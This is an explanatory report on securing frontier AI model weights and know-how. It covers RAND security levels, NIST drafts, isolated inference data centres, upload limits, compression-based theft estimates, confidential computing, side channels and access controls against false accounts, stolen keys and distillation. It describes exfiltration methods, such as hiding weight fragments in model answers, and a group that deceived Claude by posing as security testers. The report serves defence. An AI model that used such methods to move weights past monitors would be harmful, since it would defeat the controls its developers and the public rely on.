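AI developers also have valuable knowledge that could be stolen. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. It cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who learned a year of the field's improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power otherwise needed.

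A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately. Stolen know-how is of little direct use to someone without chips, data and engineers, but a state with all three can apply it to every model it builds afterwards.

The size of a weights file makes theft slow and conspicuous. Know-how lacks this protection because a researcher can explain some of the most important ideas in a few sentences. The same idea may also exist in code, documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of former employees, so securing any one of these is not enough.

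Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal know-how. Six are new to the framework, including looking over someone's shoulder and getting an employee to reveal information in conversation. The experts judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, because they depend on the defender's mistakes, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

The hidden recorder at OpenAI and Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic both threatened know-how more than model weights. A developer could meet a high security level for its weights and still lose much of its lead through leaks like these.

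The framework has five levels for know-how, which add to the levels for weights. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no one person can reveal all of it. At the second level, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. The third level adds formal compartments with access lists, and the fourth requires separate encryption for each compartment. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and the company restricts travel and provides living quarters on site.

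These rules slow research because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly accepted both this drawback and the need for strong protection, but disagreed about when the protection was worth it. Some from ordinary cybersecurity also questioned shielded rooms and soundproofing, which most former intelligence staff considered essential for defending against states. The former intelligence staff may know of attacks that the others have never seen, but outsiders can't check this.

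### What ordinary standards miss

Operators already have many general security standards to follow. FAI compared the most widely used ones, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 auditing scheme, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train leading models. It concluded that the standards work well for the systems they were designed for, but that none of them was written for AI training.

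Ordinary standards concentrate on detecting intruders in traffic that enters or leaves a data centre. This leaves a gap in AI data centres, because training moves enormous amounts of data between chips inside them. The connections between chips often have no point where a security tool could inspect the traffic, and tools that work on an office network may not keep up with the volume.

Checkpoints are another gap. These are copies of the unfinished model that the software saves regularly during a long training run so that the run can resume after a fault. A thief could steal the model by copying one. FAI advises operators to guard checkpoint storage as one of their most sensitive systems.

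The systems that manage the servers need similar care. Each server has a separate computer that lets administrators restart or reconfigure it remotely, even when its main software is not running. An intruder who takes over the management network can spread through the whole cluster. FAI also found that buyers have little bargaining power over the few suppliers of AI hardware, that outside classified sites, standards rarely cover stray electronic signals, and that responding to an intrusion is unusually costly because every hour of lost computing is expensive.

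FAI recommends writing an overlay instead of a new standard, starting from the SP 800-53 controls for systems where a breach would do the most harm. NIST is preparing its own AI overlays, but its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes only that an organisation already has the controls for systems where a breach would do moderate harm. That starting point is too low for a site that holds model weights a foreign state wants, though it may be reasonable for a company using AI to predict sales.

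NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), compares AI data centres with the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations. NIST can therefore build on its existing analysis of threats to supercomputers in SP 800-223 and the overlay it wrote for them in SP 800-234. Both have areas for access, management, computing and storage, but an AI data centre may also answer requests from the public, fetch outside data while doing so, and run several customers' jobs on the same chips.

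Guo and Tomlinson describe 14 areas of threat and difficulty. Sharing a data centre creates a problem of trust among three parties. Customers want to keep their data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to worry about harmful code from its tenants. Operators of the largest data centres may also find it hard to tell sabotage from accidental faults, because hardware there fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a faulty chip can produce a wrong result without warning.

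Their advice falls into six areas:

- protecting the points where users and outside data enter
- monitoring and recording activity, including requests to models and the answers
- checking every user and device continually, and using hardware that can verify software before it runs
- requiring a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service
- designing training runs to survive faults
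- planning security and its verification from the start

This is sensible, but too general for an operator to judge whether a site could withstand a particular attacker. The draft also leaves out buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff, which NIST plans to cover separately. The SL5 draft starts with most of these subjects, so the two drafts complement each other.

NIST published the draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. Guo and Tomlinson intend it as groundwork for later guidelines, so finalising it would not by itself create detailed requirements. Private companies can choose whether to use it. NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, military or classified work, unless the officials responsible for those systems agree.

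### Where the leading developers stand

Public statements give only a rough idea of how well the leading developers protect their models. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophic harm from its models. Under the old policy, the company had promised to pause development if it could not implement the required protections in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Nevo and IAPS worry about this competitive pressure.

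The commentator Zvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is keeping its existing protections and that its security must now cover insiders. For the industry as a whole, the policy recommends protection against everyone up to and including a company's chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. RAND's scheme first addresses insiders at SL3, so Anthropic's stated aim for itself seems to be around SL3.

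The available statements from other developers are the older ones that Nevo reviewed in 2025. At that time, Google DeepMind planned SL2 for some dangerous models, and OpenAI had promised nothing concrete. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI have since contributed to the SL5 draft, but according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

Outside estimates are just as imprecise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower levels. Together with the companies' statements, this suggests that the leading developers meet much of SL2 and some of SL3, and are well short of SL5. This is an informed guess, because it is based on companies' plans and outsiders' impressions rather than on inspections.

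Anthropic's regular Risk Reports describe the dangers of its models and the measures against them, and the first report under the new policy includes an appendix on the security of model weights. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, to request external reviews of these reports. A reviewer with access to the company's systems could provide much better evidence than a published promise, though the public might see only part of that evidence.

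### Whether anyone can certify a level

A company could adopt every measure on RAND's lists and still have its model weights stolen. RAND accepts this, and describes the lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It also words its claims more cautiously for the highest security level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers that its level is meant to stop, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by the attackers at that level.

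Testing can't remove doubt about whether a site is secure. Suppose government teams as good as a real attacker test a site four times a year, as Nevo proposes, and fail to break in every time. At a 95 percent confidence level, the first year's four failures are compatible with a true success rate for the attackers as high as 53 percent. After five years and 20 failures, the upper limit is still 14 percent, and by then both the site and the attackers will have changed. A successful attack in a test is far more informative, because it proves that the site has a weakness and shows where it is.

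RAND tries to compensate for unknown weaknesses with independent layers of defence, requiring two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer, two layers let through 9 percent of attempts, four let through 0.8 percent, and eight let through fewer than one in 10,000. But the calculation holds only if the layers are independent. If there is a 1 percent chance that one corrupt administrator or one flawed component opens all eight, the overall risk is about 1 percent however many layers the owner adds. This is why the SL5 draft requires encryption devices from two different suppliers on each link between sites.

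A site that stops most attacks may still not stop a persistent state. RAND's scores describe the chance that a single operation succeeds, and the leading states can run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind each year. If a site has a 95 percent chance of stopping each operation and a state directs ten at it, the state has about a 40 percent chance of getting in at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

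The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief approve its facilities, whereas a government site would need official accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A security chief has an incentive to approve a building that the company has already paid for, so an independent inspector would be more convincing, even if they could check only for known weaknesses.

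The levels are more useful for showing that a site's security is inadequate than for showing that it is sufficient. If engineers can keep the weights on their laptops, the developer does not meet RAND's benchmark for SL2, and an assessor can establish this without simulating an attack by a foreign intelligence service. A government or customer can use the benchmarks to rule out a site without assuming that a site that meets them is safe.

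AI also makes the levels go out of date. In 2024, RAND defined its attackers by how many people they could employ and how much they could spend, and warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. RAND's weakest attacker, with a budget of $1,000, could afford 20 runs like the $50 one that broke into Zero Energy, AISI's simulated research company. That test was too limited to show that amateurs can now break into a well-guarded data centre, but its result does mean that a budget is a much less reliable guide than it was to what an attacker can do, and that experts need to score the 38 methods again.

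## How a data centre can be built to keep a model from a state attacker

AI makes it harder to predict what an attacker with a given budget can do, so some designers concentrate on limiting the data centre's functions. In August 2026 RAND proposed a secure inference data centre, which would run finished models and do as little else as possible, because an intruder can't exploit a feature that isn't there. RAND intends the site to meet SL5, its security level for withstanding the most capable states.

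### A request's path through the site

RAND's design divides the site into partitions, so that an intruder who breaks into one does not gain control of the others. Data diodes carry information in one direction only. A common type has a light source on one side and only a light detector on the other, so no software command can send data backwards. Formally verified protocols, explained below, govern the messages that pass between partitions.

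Suppose a flood-response agency wants a model to compare evacuation plans. In a simplified site built from these parts, the request would travel like this:

1. An official types the question into a terminal outside the secure area, and a small program puts it into a fixed format.
2. The request crosses a diode into the first partition. The terminal gets no receipt, because nothing can come back along that line, so it may send the message several times in case part of it goes missing.
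3. A checker in this partition discards anything of the wrong length or format and passes the rest to the partition that holds the AI chips and the weights.
4. The model writes an answer, using only the request and whatever data the site already stores.
5. Another partition checks the answer's length and format, and a second diode carries it out at a limited speed.

With one data diode for incoming requests and another for outgoing answers, data can still travel both ways. If an attacker gets malicious code in with a request, the code can try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers. The design still helps because network data can leave at only one place, where the owner can watch it and slow it down.

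### What a proof covers

A request of 100 characters, stored at eight bits each, can take 2^800 forms, so nobody can test a checker on all of them. Formal verification replaces testing with a mathematical proof that a program or circuit follows a stated rule for every possible input. A proof might show, for example, that the checker never forwards a message longer than 4,000 characters.

The proof can't show that 4,000 was a sensible limit, that the factory made the chip as designed, or that an answer of the right length and format contains no hidden data. Nobody can yet write a comparable proof for a model with a trillion weights, so it is safest to assume that an attacker already controls the model's servers and to rely on proofs about the small gates around them.

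Formal verification takes a lot of work, which limits it to small programs that rarely change. The American think tank IFP notes that leading AI developers can have billions of lines of code. RAND's design therefore uses purpose-built components with minimal features and reserves formal methods for those that need the highest assurance.

### What the owner gives up

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) describe choices very similar to those of RAND, where Comer works. They listed the steps in running a data centre, cut the unnecessary ones, set limits on the rest, and repeated the process. The resulting site has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few staff and restricted deliveries. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

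Without a network, the model can't look up current information or use outside tools, which rules out much of what agents do. Because the software is fixed, a known flaw stays until the next approved update, although attackers will find it harder to reach than on an ordinary server. New models also have to wait for approval. A leading model stays only four to seven months ahead of open-weight ones, so if approval takes six months, the site may end up guarding a model no better than those anyone can download.

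Comer and Young's users must also tolerate delays and interruptions. A delay of several minutes is acceptable when officials are planning tomorrow's evacuation, but it may be too long for a defender facing an AI agent that breaks in within 90 minutes.

RAND says builders could start now with proven technologies. It recommends detailed design work and prototypes as the next step, so the claim that the parts work well together still has to be tested at a working site.

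### How long a theft takes

The lower the speed limit on outgoing data, the longer it takes to steal a model. A model with one trillion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it out would take about three months at one megabit per second, but only about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

A thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Engineers normally compress a model only as far as it stays fast to run. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can compress it much further and repair the damage later with extra training. They shrank a model of 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of its original training data. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent.

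The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at 2.26 bits per weight, though this model got only a twentieth as much retraining. Both models are far smaller than a leading model. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, but they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the largest models worked afterwards.

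The table assumes that a thief could compress the trillion-weight model to 1.15 bits per weight. Because the model starts at eight bits per weight rather than 16, this compression would make the theft about seven times faster.

| Limit on outgoing data | Original file | Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 3 hours |
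| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 13 days |
| 5 kilobits per second | 51 years | 7 years |

A limit on how fast data can leave a data centre protects large files much better than small ones. Organisations often adapt a public model by adding a small set of private weights, called an adapter, and a thief may need only that. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Text compression can help secure model weights*, estimate that an adapter fills 10 to 200 megabytes, and that a team of about 20 people might receive 0.7 gigabytes from its AI tools each day. At that average rate, a thief could remove the adapter in between 20 minutes and seven hours.

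The calculation also assumes that data can leave by only one route. If a developer keeps copies of the model at ten sites, each limited to one megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth from each. The theft then takes 9 days instead of 93, or 1.3 days with compression. Data can also leave through logs and maintenance connections, so the owner has to include them in the limit.

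Owners could regularly rearrange a model's weights in ways that leave its answers unchanged, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer, though restoring the whole model was much harder. They had more success with a hidden watermark that records when and where a copy was made. The watermark takes a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived ordinary retraining, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. It can help investigators trace a stolen model, but it doesn't prevent the theft.

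### When customers need a lot of data

A developer with millions of customers can't set the limit below what those customers need. Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has compromised the server and hides pieces of the weights in answers to accounts that the thief controls. The theft takes T days:

T = M·c / (E·N·s)

Here M is the model's size in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. The service sends E bits a day to each user, the thief controls N accounts, and a share s of the output can carry hidden data.

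The table uses the paper's assumptions of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, 200,000 accounts, a hidden share of one tenth, and compression to 1/32 of the original size.

| What each user receives daily | Original file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
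| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Video makes the theft so fast because it needs a far higher limit on outgoing data than text does. Brown and colleagues suggest producing speech and video on separate servers, so that the language model has to send those servers only text, which fits within a low limit.

Monitoring matters as much as the speed limit. A thief has an 83 percent chance of finishing a 188-day theft unnoticed if the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting it each day, but only a 15 percent chance if the daily chance of detection is 1 percent.

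Even text can require a high limit on outgoing data. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day, roughly the size of a leading model. A limit high enough for all this text would also let a thief take the model in a day. Theft may take longer, since some models may be larger. A reader's comment on their post cites an Anthropic report that refers to "multi-terabyte model weights". A thief who used the whole limit would also have to block every customer's answers, which someone would soon notice. Using 1 percent of the limit, a thief would need 100 days to take a one-terabyte model, or 14 with compression.

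Developers can tighten the limit by compressing the answers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed this in 2024, using an inner and an outer data centre. The inner one holds the valuable model, and both hold a weaker model that the developer can accept losing. Because the weaker model can predict most of each answer, the inner site sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outer site reconstructs the full text for the customer.

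Rinberg and colleagues tested this idea on real conversations with chatbots. They used small models adapted to particular subjects to compress the text to about a tenth of its size without losing a word. On mathematics and programming questions, asking the model to rewrite its answer concisely before compression reduced it to about 3 percent of its original size. If all of a service's traffic behaved like these samples, the one-day limit would become about ten days with compression alone and 33 with rewriting as well. A thief who compresses the weights would reduce the ten days to 1.4.

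Another method checks the answers for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to estimate, for each token, how likely it is that the claimed model produced it while running normally. An answer that carries stolen data has to contain some tokens that the model would probably not have produced. In the paper's tests, the check cut the data a thief could hide in the answers to about 0.5 percent of the maximum, with false alarms on about one token in 10,000. The check has to run on a computer that the attacker doesn't control.

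Anthropic has adopted upload limits, according to Rinberg. The Redwood proposal estimated only about a 25 percent chance that limits alone could cheaply force a thief to break into the building, but a 60 percent chance that they would be a useful line of defence. Its author isn't a security specialist, and the estimates predate the traffic figures above, which make forcing a break-in look harder for a public service.

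The kind of site RAND describes has an easier task because it has few users. If 1,000 analysts each receive 100 pages of plain text a day, at 3,000 characters a page, the site sends out 300 megabytes a day. A thief who used that entire allowance would need nine years to remove the original file and 16 months to remove the compressed one.

### Keeping the weights encrypted

Speed limits slow a thief down, while encryption makes the stolen file useless without the key. But a chip can't run an encrypted model fast enough to be practical, so the weights have to be readable somewhere while the model works. Confidential computing restricts this to a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps data and code hidden even from the machine's operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to load a model into one:

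1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores them. A separate key service holds the key.
2. A server starts a small program in the trusted execution environment. The hardware stops the operating system from reading the program's memory and disables debugging tools.
3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program's code and signs it. This signed statement is the attestation. It includes a temporary public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this environment can read.
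4. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved programs. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary key and sends it over.
5. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model.

An intruder who copies the storage gets only encrypted data. An altered program has a different fingerprint, so it never receives the key. Customers can use the same attestation to encrypt their requests so that the data centre's staff can't read them. Anthropic cites the security of its weights and the privacy of its users as reasons to adopt the method.

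AI chips complicate this because they are separate from the server's main processor. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the main processor encrypts the weights before sending them to the AI chip, which decrypts them in a protected region of its own memory. NVIDIA, which sells the chips, reports in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* that they keep 98 percent of their normal performance with these protections on. At that rate, a site would need about 1,020 protected chips to match the output of 1,000 unprotected ones.

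Attestation proves which program is running but not that it is safe. If the approved version has a flaw, it still gets the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can also start an old version with a known flaw if the owner forgot to remove it from the approved list. They recommend that several parties inspect the source code, build the program independently and check that the results are identical. Otherwise, someone who controls the computer that builds the program could insert code that leaks the weights.

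The service that manages the encryption keys is another weak point. Renting one from the cloud provider that hosts the model is convenient, but anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account could then change the service's rules and decrypt the weights. For its two highest security levels, RAND wants the trusted execution environment to generate the key and keep it inside.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

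University researchers have broken some of these protections by tampering with the machine. In October 2025, they published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted keys that up-to-date servers use to sign attestations. Someone with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

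The attack requires physical access, so guards and locked doors help against it. The danger is greater when the suspected thief owns the building. A reference design from NVIDIA lets companies run a developer's model on their own premises while the developer keeps control of the weights. Under this arrangement, the customer has the time and privacy to open the servers. The risk may be acceptable when the customer is a bank, but a developer should be much more careful about sending its best model abroad.

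Other weaknesses may not require anyone to open a server. *CloakLM* (2026) argues that weights are exposed while they are in an AI chip's memory, where other machines on the same high-speed network may be able to reach them. They are also easy to copy because software usually stores them in large, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order. CloakLM breaks up the blocks and shuffles them, so that a raw copy of the memory is scrambled. This may not fully protect the weights, since Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could partly undo a different kind of rearrangement.

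*AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that trusted execution environments "were not built to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries". It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside. The device would have no general-purpose software, and anyone outside it could only send queries and receive answers. The design follows RAND's principle of removing unnecessary functions, applied to a single piece of hardware.

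### Signals that escape the building

Computers give off radio waves, heat and sound, and draw varying amounts of power, so data can leak even from a machine without a network cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects measurements of how fast. In one experiment, malicious software used the radio signals from ordinary memory chips to send 100 kilobits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. At that speed, sending out the compressed trillion-weight model would take 133 days. Varying a processor's power consumption sent only one kilobit per second, and at that speed the same transfer would take 36 years.

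Special equipment can send data much faster. Researchers have used vibrations to send 17 megabits per second through six centimetres of steel, fast enough to move the compressed model in 18 hours. An attacker would need corrupt suppliers or staff to hide suitable devices on both sides of the steel.

Slow leaks are still dangerous because encryption keys are tiny. A typical 256-bit key would leak in about a quarter of a second at one kilobit per second. In 2013 researchers recovered encryption keys from the sounds a computer made while using them. A thief who already has the encrypted weights, perhaps copied from less secure storage, could use the key to read all of them. The seven or 50 years in the table above are therefore not reassuring if the encrypted file is easy to steal.

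MIRI suggests metal enclosures, filters on power cables, air gaps between server racks, and jammers that drown out stray signals. The cooling water could fall through open air into a tank to stop sound from travelling along the pipes. MIRI estimates that the materials for eight racks worth about $32 million would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of their value. The estimate excludes guards and inspections, and is based on three weeks of research without a prototype.

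MIRI's plan also has a different purpose, which is to verify that countries keep to a treaty on AI. It therefore treats the data centre's owner as the suspect, and the owner loses if inspectors catch a single violation. Sending a few kilobits per second is harmless in that case because it is too slow for secret training. An owner guarding against theft also has to protect keys, which are small enough to leak at that rate, and a foreign spy agency may not mind being caught after it has the weights.

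### Suppliers and staff

A state could plant a fault in a chip or its firmware, the basic software that controls a device, before the equipment reaches the site. Some chips run only firmware that carries the maker's digital signature, but this doesn't help if the attacker altered the firmware before the maker signed it. IAPS recommends getting key parts from outside China and having the US Commerce Department map the supply chains of AI data centres. Avoiding Chinese parts would remove some opportunities for sabotage, but a foreign agent can also work in an American or Taiwanese factory.

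Inspectors can compare equipment with the approved design by X-raying it or taking it apart. If they always recognise a hidden device, the earlier formula for repeated attacks also gives their chance of finding one in a random sample. A sample of ten racks gives them a 65 percent chance of discovering tampering that affects one rack in ten, but only 10 percent if it affects one in a hundred. Sampling therefore works much better against a country that needs thousands of hidden devices to break a treaty than against a thief who needs one. Destroying ten racks costs $40 million at MIRI's price of $4 million each.

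RAND's layout offers some protection against faults that inspectors miss, because a corrupted chip still has to get the data past the exit. Under the Redwood proposal, several simple monitors, some made by entirely different processes, would watch the outgoing cable, so a spy agency would have to corrupt all of them.

Staff can carry data out in a pocket, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Bag searches and working metal detectors may therefore protect the weights as much as a sophisticated network does. A proposal from Redwood describes a building with one entrance, where staff would work in groups of five, guards would search everyone who leaves, and no equipment would ever come out.

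Comer and Young would keep as few people on site as possible, but hardware fails every day in large AI data centres. The owner has to install spare machines in advance, accept shrinking capacity between visits, or let technicians in more often. Encryption reduces the risk from technicians, because any files they take from storage are unreadable. Administrators who can change the key service's rules are more dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest recording every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

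Outsiders would struggle to check whether a site follows such rules. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining the attestations of individual chips with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters, so that a government or customer could check the whole site remotely. Most of the technology exists in some form, but Aarne notes that nobody has standardised it, so a law or contract can't yet require it.

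### Why training is harder to protect

RAND's design works because a finished model doesn't change. During training, each change researchers make to the software may invalidate a proof or require a new approved fingerprint. Researchers also need to study the results, so more data has to reach them. The Redwood proposal would let approved researchers work in an intermediate data centre next to the inner one, with a second limit on what leaves the intermediate centre.

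Training also spreads one job across far more machines than inference does. MIRI calculates that isolating a group of eight racks for inference might take only a handful of converters on its optical cables. For the most demanding training, the same group would need hundreds, costing up to several percent as much as the servers.

In some ways, though, training is easier to protect. It serves no customers, so the owner can set a much lower limit on outgoing data. The training data can enter through a diode without opening a way out, although a diode doesn't detect poisoned data. A thief who copies the weights early gets an unfinished model. *CloakLM* also argues that weights are less exposed during training because they keep changing and usually sit on equipment the developer controls tightly.

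The weights also have to be protected until they get from the training site to the site that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to do this. The developer can train on well-guarded ordinary servers and destroy the unencrypted copy afterwards, or train inside a trusted execution environment so that no unencrypted copy ever exists outside it. The first is simpler, but it works only if the developer finds and destroys every unencrypted copy. Researchers sometimes keep weights on their own laptops, according to the talk *Security*, and a thief could steal those copies without attacking the secure site.

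## Controlling who can use the most capable models

A well-guarded data centre protects a model's weights from theft, but most attackers don't need to steal them. They send requests to the model as customers do, or download a weaker model that its developer has published. Developers and governments therefore also try to control who can use a model, and these two kinds of access need different controls.

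### False accounts

The simplest way to get access to a capable model is to open an account and lie about the intended use. GTG-1002, the Chinese group that attacked 30 organisations in 2025, did this by telling Claude that it was testing clients' defences. The 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied show that such misuse is common.

Providers respond with identity checks and misuse detection. An identity check makes it harder for a banned customer to come back and gives investigators a name. But criminals can defeat these checks. Anthropic found that GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking group that tried to reach an unreleased Claude model, also mass-produced identity-verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Verifying a customer's identity also doesn't prove good intentions, since a qualified security tester can attack a system without its owner's permission.

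Misuse detection relies on software that scans requests and answers, blocks dangerous ones and alerts staff to suspicious accounts. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the leading companies' results as mixed and pointed to a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

A hypothetical example shows why the trade-off is difficult. Suppose a service receives a million security questions a day, and attackers send 1,000 of them. If the software blocks 90 percent of the attackers' questions and 1 percent of the others, it stops 900 questions from attackers and 9,990 from honest users. More than nine in ten of the blocked questions are therefore legitimate. A provider that knows which customers are professional defenders can relax the filter for them, so identity checks and misuse detection work better together.

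### Stolen keys and resellers

An attacker can avoid opening an account by stealing someone else's API key. Anthropic lists three benefits to the thief: the key can be resold, the victim pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the victim's name. The lone activist who attacked European political parties ran Claude this way for a month. GTG-50020 broke into an AI vendor's testing system, took its keys for several providers' models, and automatically switched its own attacks to those keys.

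Customers accidentally left many of these keys in public code, phone apps or websites. An identity check doesn't help, because the key belongs to a customer who has already passed it. The provider has to notice that the customer's behaviour has changed, and customers have to guard their keys as carefully as the passwords to their main systems. Since June 2026 OpenAI has required individuals who use its most permissive cyber models to use phishing-resistant logins. That protects the account, but a thief who copies a key from a public web page doesn't need to log in.

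Brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to leading models and replace each key when it stops working. Martin reported that the UK's NCSC named illegal resellers as one of the two main sources of models used in the autumn attacks. Providers can see a reseller's traffic and ban its accounts, but they can't see who its customers are. According to ASIS International, a House committee report found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries even after American developers tightened their controls.

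Buyers can't rely on these sellers. Anthropic found that a group it calls GTG-50021 advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' Claude login details to sell to other resellers. This kind of fraud can hurt attackers as well as honest customers looking for a bargain, and it probably deters some buyers.

### Open-weight models and the chips to run them

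People can use open-weight models without an account, and nobody can ban those users. The DeepSeek models common among ARTEX users also rarely refuse requests, so hardware is the remaining place to apply a control.

A customer check requires a cloud provider to find out who is renting its chips and may require it to report suspicious or very large jobs. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that President Biden's 2023 order on AI included rules for cloud companies. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

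Checks of this kind work much better for large training runs than for attacks. The Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX processed about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion. Assuming a rented eight-chip server handles 10,000 tokens a second, it could do that work in about 39 hours. A rule that applies only to huge jobs would therefore cover the training of a leading model but not this attack.

A cloud provider could instead check every customer, however small. This would inconvenience many honest people, and it would miss an attacker who had taken over a legitimate customer's cloud account, as one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. It would also miss anyone who uses their own chips. Limits on chip exports can reduce the number of agents a country runs at once, but they can't prevent a single operation because it needs so few chips.

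### Distillation

Distillation can give a rival developer much of the leading model's ability, though not the model itself. If that developer publishes the resulting model, anyone can use it.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies allegedly obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, starting in late 2024 or earlier. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies also thought the Chinese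 government probably knew about the distillation.

The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique that developers routinely use on their own models. They object to the false accounts, the coordination and the efforts to get round providers' controls. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes systems that spread requests across many accounts and platforms, so the activity may look like normal use to each provider and in each part of its monitoring. Billions of tokens over millions of requests is very roughly a thousand tokens per request, about the length of an ordinary long answer.

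The price of output does not prevent a company from copying a model. Even at the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for output from its newest restricted model, a billion tokens would cost $40,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading model. The copying company still has to pay for its own training, but it avoids much of the research.

Just Security also notes research suggesting that distilled models can keep substantial abilities while having weaker safeguards than the originals. This matters for cyber-operations because Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, all publish open-weight models. The accusation of distillation doesn't establish how much of those models' hacking skill came from American models, and their developers also do their own research.

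Developers can look for accounts that act together, and governments can help by comparing what several providers see. The US government promised in spring 2026 to fight distillation, but Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that its plan would frighten Chinese developers. Restricting access to a model doesn't fully protect it from distillation. Anthropic found no attackers using its Fable or Mythos-class models in the cases it published in September, but it found one case of illicit distillation involving them.

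### How Anthropic released Mythos

A developer can also withhold a model from the public and offer it only to organisations it has checked. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

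| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Up to $100 million in free use, then $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens |
| 2 June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) | Safeguards on risky requests, and Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days |
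| 6 October | Qualifying security professionals (Mythos 5.1 and other models) | Three tiers of access, according to the applicant's work |
| November | Vetted defenders and life scientists (Mythos 5.2) | $8 and $40 per million tokens, with data kept for 30 days by default |

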